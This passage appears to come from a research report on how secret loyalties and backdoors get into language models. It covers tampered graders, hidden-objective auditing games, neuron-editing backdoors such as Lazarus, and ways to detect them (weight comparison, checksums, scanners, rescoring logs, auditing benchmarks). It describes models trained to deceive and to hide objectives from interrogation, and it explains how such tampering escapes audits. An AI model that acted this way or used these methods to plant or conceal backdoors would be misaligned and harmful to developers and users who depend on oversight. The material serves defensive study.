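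Attackers can also compromise safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Bowers and colleagues (2026) installed a backdoor in one with 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

### A model trained to please its graders

A model trained with a biased grader may learn to look for whatever the grader rewards, in addition to learning the particular answers that scored well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with that goal and tested whether investigators could discover it.

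Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They then trained it to act on these biases and to hide this when questioned. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the work took months. The researchers planted beliefs about graders in the model but did not corrupt a real grader.

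Four teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

We can't tell from the result which kind of access made the difference, because there were only four teams and the weights and data were always provided together. According to UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, the teams combined the two by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features, to connect the model's odd behaviour with the training documents about reward models. In some cases, simply searching the training data by meaning gave similar results.

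Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success again depended mainly on interpretability tools and searching the training data. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used this task while developing the agents.

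Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They kept a few biases out of the later training stages, and the model exploited those too, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. For instance, it would write that July has 31.0 days, because of a supposed preference for decimals. Training against interrogation then cut its confessions almost to zero. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply had worked a little on the original but failed on the replica. An internal feature became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to ordinary text about chemistry and technology, so it would be a poor detector by itself.

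A newer method achieves more with less access. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the replica and the original Llama on the same ordinary web text. At each point in the text, they listed the 100 possible next tokens whose scores training had raised the most, then counted how often each token was listed. "AI" appeared most often, closely followed by "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although none of the text was about them. Spanish or multilingual text revealed another bias, about colour words in Spanish answers.

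The method works without the weights, but it needs a copy of the model from before the suspicious training and the scores both models give to possible next tokens. A company may not offer those scores to its customers.

These successes probably make a tampered grader look easier to find than it would be. The Marks model learned its biases from documents that described them, and investigators could search for those documents. When the tampering is in the scores, the training data contains no text about the bias. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this matters in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, half from documents describing the behaviour and half from conversations demonstrating it, and had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent did better on the models trained from documents, and white-box tools hardly helped on those trained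 from conversations. A model trained with a grader learns from its own scored answers, which resemble demonstrations more than descriptions.

The most successful tool in *AuditBench* used only the target model's inputs and outputs, which also complicates the lesson about access. A second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, and this raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. But some of the behaviours, such as flattery, showed in ordinary conversation, and the agent could make ten guesses per model. An auditor of a real model would have to decide which guess was right.

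### A corrupt grader outlasts the models it trains

Restoring an earlier model removes a preference that came from a grader, as it did for GPT-4o. But the grader is a separate file, and if the company uses it to train the next model, that model will learn the same preference even if it shares no weights with the old one. In this respect, a tampered grader is more dangerous than a batch of poisoned data that a company uses once.

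Replacing the tampered grader doesn't undo its effect on the assistant, either. Suppose the developer continues training the assistant that now recommends Halden 23% of the time, this time with an untampered grader. The ten bids are equally good, so all ten recommendations get the same score. Under the formula, equal scores leave the odds between them unchanged, and Halden stays at 23%. Real training is noisier and might weaken the preference. To remove it reliably, the developer would have to penalise it, which requires knowing about it, or go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering and train again.

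### What remains after training

A company ships the model, or runs it for customers, but keeps or deletes the reward model, rubrics and tests used to grade it in training. An auditor who examines the shipped weights might find a preference for Halden but couldn't tell from them whether a grader, a poisoned dataset or the public web had caused it. The evidence about the grader is in the records of the training run.

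A history of the grading set-up is a useful record. It should contain each version of each rubric, with its author and approver, and checksums of the reward models and automatic tests. It should also contain the weight given to each signal, since changing those weights alone can be enough to tamper with the grading. If the company stores the version number with every score, an investigator can tell which answers a suspicious edit affected. This history has the same limits as a log of system prompts.

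OpenAI was able to publish a fairly detailed explanation of its sycophancy problem on 2 May 2025, four days after it began the rollback, presumably because it had good records of what had changed. But it could only say what had probably happened. A list of changes narrows the search, but finding the cause may require retraining the model without each change.

The other important record is the training log, which contains the prompts, the answers and their scores. An auditor can have an independent grader rescore the old answers and look for a pattern in the disagreements. If the original grader gave higher scores than the independent one to answers that recommend Halden, but not to answers that recommend the other nine firms, that is strong evidence that the original grader was biased. If the original grader still exists, the auditor can run a cleaner test by changing only the firm's name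 in an answer and having the grader score both versions.

An auditor who already suspected Halden could find the bias by questioning the finished model a few hundred times. Re-scoring the logged answers also shows what caused the bias, and it helps even when the auditor has no particular principal in mind. The auditor can sort the whole log by how much the original and new scores disagree, then read the answers at the top.

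Checking the training log has another advantage against backdoors. Testers of a finished model may never think of the trigger, but the log must contain it, because a grader can teach the model to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears during training. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, about one prompt in twenty had to carry the trigger, so a random sample of 100 would include about five such prompts. They measured their attack with a version of this test. They removed the trigger from the prompts and had a clean reward model score the answers, which revealed the harmful ones.

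The second grader has to be independent of the first. If it learned from the same human judgements, it may have the same corruption, and if it comes from the same company, the same insider may have had access to it. Two untampered graders will also score many things differently, such as redundant spacing, so the top of the sorted list will contain many quirks unrelated to tampering. A bonus of β spread thinly over ordinary answers could be well down the list. To find it, the auditor would need to group the answers by whom they benefit, which again requires guessing the principal.

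All of this depends on the company keeping the logs. They are large and may contain users' conversations, and few outsiders would normally be allowed to see them. If the company deletes them when training ends, a later investigator can test only the finished model, much like the team that failed in the Anthropic experiment.

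## Backdoors made by editing a few neurons

Someone with permission to write to the file that stores a model's weights can change its behaviour without poisoning any data or grader. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Lazare, veni foras* (Latin for "Lazarus, come forth") that they had planted backdoors in three open models by rewriting fewer than ten neurons in each. They call the method Lazarus.

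### What an idle neuron does

A neuron in a language model is a small calculation. It takes in the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and produces one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern to the internal state:

contribution = activation × pattern

A neuron's weights determine how it calculates its activation and what its pattern is. In the model's last layer, the neuron's contribution directly makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

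When a neuron's activation is close to zero, its contribution is too, whatever the pattern. Many neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the models in the study, has more than 12,000 neurons in the relevant part of its last layer. Zeng and colleagues found they could silence 128 of them with an average KL divergence from the original model of less than 0.001, far too little for a user to notice.

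Lazarus rewrites a few of these idle neurons so that they add almost nothing to the model's output on ordinary text but activate when a trigger appears. Each one then forces the model to write one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. Ordinary behaviour hardly changes, because the model did not depend on these neurons before the edit either.

### Success rates and benchmark scores

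The edited models worked as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted command only printed a harmless marker. The table gives results for triggers that the agent came across during its work:

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Command issued with the trigger | Average KL divergence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
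| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

None of these versions issued the command without the trigger. Success rates on Qwen and the third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

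The simplest version of Lazarus needs no retraining, because the researchers calculated the new weights directly. But that version sometimes badly disrupted the model's predictions on ordinary text, with an average KL divergence as high as 6.9 for Nemotron. The figures in the table are for a tuned version, in which the researchers then trained only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps.

Most of the tests also used recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would have predicted the command at the right point. When Nemotron generated its own text, it issued the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger. For one of the two types of trigger, it also issued the command in 3 of 2,169 sessions where the trigger was absent.

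Two edited versions of the Qwen model scored close to the original on benchmarks. The original solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and the edited versions each solved 37. With one attempt per task, chance could explain a gap of that size. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original was right 61.7% of the time and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, all three scored between 65% and 66%.

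### A short, fixed command

A seven-token command can do serious harm because it can start a much longer program. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a Nemotron agent with ten edited neurons spent three turns repairing a web server as asked. When the server returned a connection error, the agent downloaded the researchers' script and ran it with full control of the test machine.

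The command also has to be in the layout that the agent's software expects. Zeng and colleagues made one edit, using 60 neurons, that was meant to work with many layouts. In recorded sessions, Qwen predicted the complete command 75% of the time with one agent program, 26% with a second, and 40% with a third, whose layout the researchers had not used in preparing the edit. In most of the failures with the second program, the model got the command right but the punctuation around it wrong. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses is therefore less likely to succeed.

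This backdoor is the narrowest type in the secret-loyalty grid, with a fixed trigger and a fixed act. Editing a few neurons could make the town hall's purchasing assistant write "Halden" whenever a tender contained a certain reference number. The assistant might then give reasons for that answer, since it continues from whatever it has already written. But the edit could not make it look for opportunities to help Halden or judge when it was safe to do so.

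### Getting permission to write to the file

An attacker must be able to change the stored weights before the model goes into use. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from Microsoft's guidance that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. Some insiders already have it, as does anyone who uploads an altered copy of an open model to a public site, although they must still persuade people to use it. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

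The edit requires less expertise than one might expect. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. In February 2026 Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea on its own. Microsoft told security teams inside and outside the company, then spent months testing the method and developing defences before publishing it. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents made similar edits, also without training, to models that process images as well as text.

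With the same write access, an attacker could replace the whole checkpoint with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and worry about it more than about direct changes to weights.

| | Editing a few neurons | Replacing the whole checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A copy of the model and some example sessions | Training a complete poisoned model |
| What it can produce | A short, fixed output after a trigger | Anything training can produce, perhaps including a broad secret loyalty |
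| Difference from the original weights | A handful of neurons | Possibly every weight |
| Does a trusted checksum reveal it? | Yes | Yes |

Swapping in a poisoned model changes far more of the file than editing a few neurons, but it doesn't necessarily look more suspicious. If a company updates its model every few weeks, its staff expect the weights to differ throughout each new version, and they might mistake a poisoned model for the next update. An attacker who edits a few neurons can't pass the change off as an update, because ordinary training doesn't normally change seven neurons and leave the rest alone.

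### Searching without the original

Zeng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the edit in the weights without a clean copy for comparison. They had two leading AI models audit 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, one at a time. The auditing model could examine the weights and run the suspect model for up to two hours, but the researchers didn't tell it the trigger, the command or where to look.

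| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a checkpoint as edited, but it never labeled one clean. Opus 5.5 often did, and about a third of the checkpoints it labeled clean had been edited (47 of 143).

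The researchers also built an automatic detector, using what they had learned from AI agents and from their own construction. It combines five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as whether a neuron has unusually large weights or an unusually strong preference for a single token in its pattern. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. At the measured rates, if one uploaded model in a thousand were edited, the detector would flag about 106 clean models for every edited one it caught.

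A mathematical result helps explain why the edit shows in the weights at all. To force a token, a neuron has to outweigh everything in the model that favours other tokens. Each neuron in these models has three lists of weights: two that determine its activation and one that is its pattern. Zeng and colleagues prove that if there is exactly one edited neuron per token, each of them satisfies

*g* × *u* × *d* ≥ *γ* / *H*

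Here *g*, *u* and *d* are the sizes of the three lists, *γ* is a minimum strength for the neurons' combined effect, and *H* depends on the size of the internal states they respond to. A strong effect therefore requires some large weights. A scan for large products is certain to catch the edited neurons if *γ* is high enough, but it can also flag unedited neurons with large weights.

All the edited checkpoints were made with one method from three base models, so the detection rates may not hold for other edits. Other groups' results vary. Dabholkar and colleagues report that an AI agent flagged every model they had edited and no clean ones. The scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) classified four of five edited models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

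In an early Microsoft trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint, but its instructions included an example that happened to give the location of one of them. In a separate session, Claude was given the unedited checkpoint and wrongly concluded that someone had tampered with it.

Pogorelec quotes Microsoft's Papailiopoulos as saying that frontier agents can spot anomalous edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

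### Comparing with the original

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from those in the suspect file. After a Lazarus edit, the differences are large in a few neurons and zero everywhere else.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many weights slightly, and rounding the weights to save memory also affects the whole model. Large changes to a few neurons should therefore still stand out in a model that someone has also fine-tuned or compressed, but the defender has to judge what counts as unusual instead of checking for an exact match.

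Comparing a model's weights with the original's is less conclusive when the backdoor came from poisoned data, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the weights of poisoned models differed more from the original's than those of models fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. To use this test, a defender would need both the original and a model fine-tuned in that way on clean data.

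A checksum is a much quicker test, and changing even one digit of one weight alters it. But the expected value has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. As Tanveer points out, a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless.

Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs the checkpoint's checksum with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who edits the weights can calculate a new checksum but can't sign it without the private key. In the signed record, the developer can also list which earlier version the model came from and what fine-tuning it has had since.

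Signing a file doesn't make it safe, as Amazon's valid signature on the tampered version of Q Developer showed. Zeng and colleagues say that checking a model when it arrives isn't enough, because someone could edit it later. The server could repeat the check each time it loads the weights.

A checksum changes with every version of a model, so it can't help anyone assess a legitimate update. Comparing the weights shows where two versions differ and by how much. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises organisations to compare each model's weights with those of its stated original before deploying it, and again whenever they update it.

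The comparison is reliable only if the copy used as the original is authentic. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested an audit for models that someone had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. By comparing each model with its base, the audit distinguished 57 altered models from 37 benign variants quite well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But if someone passes off the altered model as the original, the comparison will show no difference.

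### Traces without damage

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights lower priority than data poisoning because they expect such changes to leave clear forensic signs. Their examples are pruning, which sets weights to zero, and adding random noise. Zeros are easy to find. Noise makes the model much worse at predicting text, and the drop stands out against the results developers record for each saved checkpoint.

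The tuned version of Lazarus doesn't need to set weights to zero, and it affects ordinary predictions so little that a developer watching for a sudden loss of performance would probably miss it. The version that was calculated but not tuned affects some models much more, so it would have been easier to catch this way.

Pruning and noise were poor examples to generalise from because they damage a model, which someone planting a backdoor has good reason to avoid. A counterexample already existed in 2023, when the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to a public site, as Zeng and colleagues recount. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

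Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion still holds for developers that keep trusted copies of their checkpoints, because comparing a model against them reveals the edit even when its performance doesn't. The conclusion is much weaker for people who download a modified model and can't tell which original it came from. They have to rely on scanners, and the best of Zeng and colleagues' methods missed about one in twelve edited checkpoints.

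### Further training and compression

Zeng and colleagues tested their backdoors in the edited checkpoints without changing them further, so their success rates may not apply after fine-tuning or compression. Tanveer writes that whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning or conversion of the model "must be evaluated".

The backdoor might survive fine-tuning, because a neuron that stays inactive on the new training examples has almost no effect on the model's answers, so training is unlikely to change it much. But fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, and the neuron may stop responding to the trigger once its input has changed. The backdoor might therefore survive a short course of training on a few tasks but not months of further training.

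Compression usually stores each weight with fewer digits. This rounding slightly changes both the edited neurons and the internal state they respond to, so it might break a backdoor by luck, but a defender can't rely on it.

Removing idle neurons seems a more promising defence, because Lazarus uses them. Zeng and colleagues mention an older method that deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model, but they don't say whether it would remove their backdoor. Pruning did not always work for Tanveer, as one model still produced the planted output after a 1% pruning test.

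### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Other backdoors are far harder to find than these. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that inspection can't reveal certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They considered a client who pays a contractor to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might commission one to approve or reject loan applications. The contractor wants to be able to reverse any decision later by slightly changing the application.

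One of their constructions works for any classifier. The contractor adds a component that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and reverses the classifier's decision if they do. If signatures can't be forged, nobody can produce such an input without the contractor's private key, so even a tester who can send unlimited inputs to both the original and the altered model has no practical way to find one on which they differ. The backdoor is hidden only from black-box tests, because someone who inspects the model itself could see the added component.

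Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. A malicious contractor instead draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, which looks random but contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, no practical test can detect the backdoor noticeably better than guessing.

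If their cryptographic assumptions hold, these proofs mean that no general scanner can be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and scanners find most Lazarus edits because they leave unusually large weights. The white-box result also doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

They also don't protect an attacker from a defender who holds a trusted original. In the white-box proof, the inspector sees one finished model and has to decide whether the contractor trained it honestly, with no clean version for comparison. If the bank already has the honest model and someone later replaces it with a backdoored one, at least one weight must be different, so a checksum will reveal the change and the bank can reject the file without understanding the backdoor.

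If the contractor had planted the backdoor during the original training, the bank's trusted copy would contain it too, so the bank would need evidence about the training itself. The bank could guard against the construction that hides a pattern in random weights by choosing the random numbers and checking that the contractor had used them.

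## How the routes compare in access, durability and detection

Each entry in this table is marked M if it rests on an experiment or a documented incident, and A if it rests on argument.

| Route | Access needed | What the change survives | Check most likely to find it | Check most likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit the live file (M) | Restarts and new models, until someone restores the text (A) | Comparing the live prompt with the approved one (A) | An audit of the model alone (A) |
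| Tool instruction | Control of a tool or package that the agent loads (M) | Replacement of the model, until users update or disconnect (A) | Comparing the new version with the last one (A) | A signature check (M) |
| Data-trained backdoor | Some training data: 250 documents for gibberish, far more for harmful commands (M) | Often, later training on clean data (M) | A trigger scanner, if the trigger is fixed text (M) | Standard benchmarks (M) |
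| Narrow loyalty | About 60,000 fine-tuning examples in the one test (M) | Perhaps some later training (A) | Monitoring the training data (M) | Questions from someone who doesn't know the principal (M) |
| Diffuse shift | Much of a fine-tuning set, or the model that writes it (M) | Mixed results: some shifts wash out, others resist removal (M) | Repeated questions to this model and another (M) | Reading training examples one by one (M) |
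| Tampered grader | The grader itself, or about 5% of human judgements (M) | Replacement of the model, if the company reuses the grader (A) | Rescoring logged answers with a second grader (A) | Testing the grader on clean examples (M) |
| Direct weight edit | Permission to write to the stored weights (M) | Restarts, and perhaps some later training (A) | Comparing the weights with a trusted original (A) | Standard benchmarks (M) |

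Eighteen of the 28 entries are based on measurements, but only two of the seven durability entries are. Researchers usually stop once a model misbehaves as planned, and few go on to train it for months more, as a company would. Most measurements also come from models much smaller than the ones companies now sell.

Four of the entries on the most promising check rest on reasonable arguments rather than experiments. For prompts, tools and weight edits, the check compares the suspect item with an earlier version, and no experiment is needed to show that different files have different checksums. Nobody has measured whether companies keep the earlier version and look at it. Rescoring is less certain, because two honest graders can also disagree.

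Every route has drawbacks for the culprit. One sentence is enough to tamper with a prompt, but restoring the old text undoes the change completely. A tampered grader can outlast the models it trains, but few people have the access needed to use this route. Any ranking of the routes therefore depends on which criteria its author considers most important.

### Three published rankings

An essay on secretly loyal AIs from October 2025 rates ten ways of giving a model a secret loyalty by how plausible they are.

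| Route | Rating | How the cases bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text clause in the system prompt | Low | Mostly support it |
| Coded clause in the system prompt, which only a specially trained model can read | High | Leave it untouched |
| Fine-tuning a sleeper agent | Medium | Support it for simple backdoors |
| Subliminal learning | Medium | Support it for simple preferences |
| Human feedback | Low | Support it for annotators, weaken it for insiders |
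| AI feedback, by changing the rules the judge applies | High | Leave it mostly untouched |
| Automatic tests used as rewards | Low | Leave it untouched |
| Pretraining data | Low | Support it for complex behaviour |
| Retrieved text, tools and other parts of the system | Medium | Support it for single commands |
| AI systems that research new methods for the culprit | Very high | Partly support it |

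The Grok incidents support the essay's argument that a plain-text clause probably wouldn't stay hidden. But the February line was discovered because the public could ask Grok for its instructions. Far fewer people would be likely to ask an assistant used only by a company's research staff, so a clause in its prompt might last longer.

The essay's reasons against tampering through human feedback are that rating enough answers oneself would take too much work and that bribing anonymous annotators would leave a paper trail. Rando and Tramèr's figure of 5% supports this. The GPT-4o episode weakens it, because changes that included a reward based on users' ratings altered OpenAI's main product without anyone bribing an annotator. The effect was accidental, so the episode shows how far such a change can reach but not whether someone could keep it secret.

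The essay's highest rating has gained some support since 2025. Claude came up with the central idea for editing a few neurons, and in another project it wrote training data that passed a safety screen. Researchers had openly asked it to do so in both cases, so neither case shows that an employee could get the same help unnoticed.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the poisoning of training data first, while the essay rates pretraining data low, largely because the two rankings cover different attacks. The essay rates routes for instilling a sophisticated loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne rank routes for any attack, including crude ones, and they too are unsure whether pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

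One calculation for crude backdoors supposes that a model with 5 trillion parameters trains on 100 trillion tokens, and that a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. This assumes that the 250-document figure, measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters, also holds for a model nearly 400 times as large. The estimate also applies only to backdoors that make a model output gibberish.

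The cases weaken their low priority for direct changes to weights, at least for users who have no trusted original to compare with.

Counting known incidents favours the routes that are easiest to detect, so the Grok and Amazon Q incidents are not a good reason to move prompts and tools to the top of the list. People learned of both incidents because the changes were made in text, which is easy to read. If someone had poisoned a company's training data with equal success, the incident might still be unknown.

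Banerjee and Aarne call broad ideological bias the least concerning kind of subversion because evaluators can find it easily, although they also write that it could be "quite harmful" if many people used the model. The DeepSeek evaluations support the claim that it is easy to find when the slant is strong and evaluators have other models to compare with. A weak slant is harder to detect, as the arithmetic below shows.

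Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, offers a third ranking. It argues that if a company doesn't reliably prevent model swaps, the easiest route to a secretly loyal AI is probably to replace a widely used model with one that someone has fine-tuned or prompted to be loyal and that no auditor has tested. The author suspects that leading companies don't reliably prevent such swaps. The Grok edits support the part about prompts, but none of the cases involved secretly replacing a whole model, so they provide no evidence for or against the rest of the argument.

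The October essay disagrees, since it regards getting a disloyal copy into general use as the hard part. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the company. The culprit has to persuade several teams if a new model needs their consent, but nobody if one account can overwrite the file that the servers load. Which description fits depends on each company's access controls, so experiments on models can't settle it.

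### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a town hall's assistant has to choose between Halden's water meters and an equally good rival's. The honest version chooses Halden 50% of the time and the altered version 55%. An auditor asks both versions many such questions and wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and catches a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

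*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, this gives

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

An auditor can collect 1,560 answers from each model in an afternoon, but smaller differences require many more answers because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

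| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52.5% | about 6,260 |
| 3% and 5% | about 1,500 |
| 50% and 50.5% | about 157,000 |

The rates of 3% and 5% are close to those in the American evaluation of DeepSeek in English. The model in the last row always chooses Halden in 1% of comparisons and is fair in the rest, which shifts its overall rate of choosing Halden by only half a percentage point.

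These figures apply to one question or one kind of question. An auditor who tests 100 topics this way should expect about five false alarms even if nobody has tampered with the model. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the auditor would need a stricter test, with about 3,700 answers per topic from each model. The questions must also vary, since 1,560 answers to the same question reveal little about how the model answers others.

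A rare trigger defeats this method altogether. If one prompt in a million contains it, the chance that at least one of 1,560 random prompts does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,560 ≈ 0.0016, or about 0.16%.

Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and they would still have to recognise the one strange answer. The set of questions that reliably detects a small slant present in every conversation is therefore almost useless for detecting a backdoor.

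Auditors can improve their chances of finding a trigger by choosing prompts instead of drawing them at random. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that compares planted loyalties with goals that arise by accident, notes that a loyal model may need to recognise its principal to take instructions. Auditors could pretend to be that principal. If good guesses raised the share of prompts containing the trigger from one in a million to one in a thousand, 1,560 prompts would have a 79% chance of including it. However, the essay adds that a competent attacker would have trained the model to ignore the obvious versions of such tests.

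### What the auditing benchmarks found

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well auditors find hidden behaviours without being told what to look for. The broadest is *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four models. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four models with a given behaviour differed in whether they learned it from documents or conversations, and in how strongly the researchers then trained them not to disclose it.

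An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows what some of the extra tools added.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model starts many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
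| A helper model writes many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three techniques worked only when a helper model did the routine work. Without one, the agent never tried the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Some tools hindered the agent. Steering a model towards honesty, for example, often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

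White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Even where white-box tools helped, a black-box tool often did better. For example, one model opposed AI regulation when users discussed particular laws. The agent found this in one of 16 investigations by chatting alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoders (a white-box tool), and in 15 when a helper model wrote openings (a black-box tool).

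Another behaviour in the set resembles a narrow loyalty, in that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The white-box tools did not help the agent find it. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this technique and a helper model, the agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had planted it. A model's output can thus expose the condition that activates a behaviour without containing any admission of it. The same kind of technique revealed nothing about the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* unless the auditor already knew the principal, though that test used 30 answers per model at each level and no helper.

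The hardest models to audit in *AuditBench* had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Across all the tools, the agent found their behaviours 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Human auditors also did badly in one contest that Kocher and colleagues describe, classifying only one of five models correctly.

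*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, in models that handled clinical questions, the value of white-box tools depended on which bias the researchers had planted. All three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find a bias about race, but steering made the agent worse at finding a bias about age. Models that put their bias into words more often were easier to audit with black-box methods, with a correlation of 0.79.

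It is hard to tell which of these results would carry over to real tampering. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of white-box tools still varied widely between training methods, and no method consistently made quirks the easiest or hardest to find. A quirk became much harder to find when the researchers passed it to a second model, built on a different base, by training that model on the first one's answers. Companies often train models on the output of other models, so quirks planted directly for benchmarks may be easier to find than real tampering.

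The benchmarks also cover only behaviour that researchers planted through training, not changes to the system around the model, so their results apply to backdoors, loyalties and shifts. An auditor who found every hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* would still miss an instruction in a system prompt if nobody gave them the prompt.

### When there is no clean version

The calculation with 1,560 answers required a second model because the auditor doesn't know how often an honest assistant would choose Halden. Bids are never exactly equal, and an honest model has biases too. The second model is used to estimate that rate, so the result can be no more trustworthy than that model. If the auditor knew the rate was exactly 50%, about 780 answers from the suspect model would be enough.

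A good reference is easy to keep for some routes, such as edits to a system prompt or a weights file. The original differs from the altered version only by the edit, so any difference needs an explanation. A model from before fine-tuning is a less exact reference, because the auditor has to separate planted differences from legitimate ones.

A model poisoned during pretraining may have no clean version to compare it with, unless the developer pretrains again without the poisoned data. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it differs in too many ways unrelated to tampering.

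An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also use it to make rare behaviour more common in tests. Kocher and colleagues describe a technique called logit diff amplification, which requires both versions. It compares the scores they give to each possible next token, enlarges the difference and generates text from the result. If fine-tuning made some behaviour slightly more likely, that behaviour appears more often in the generated text, so the auditor needs fewer prompts to find it.

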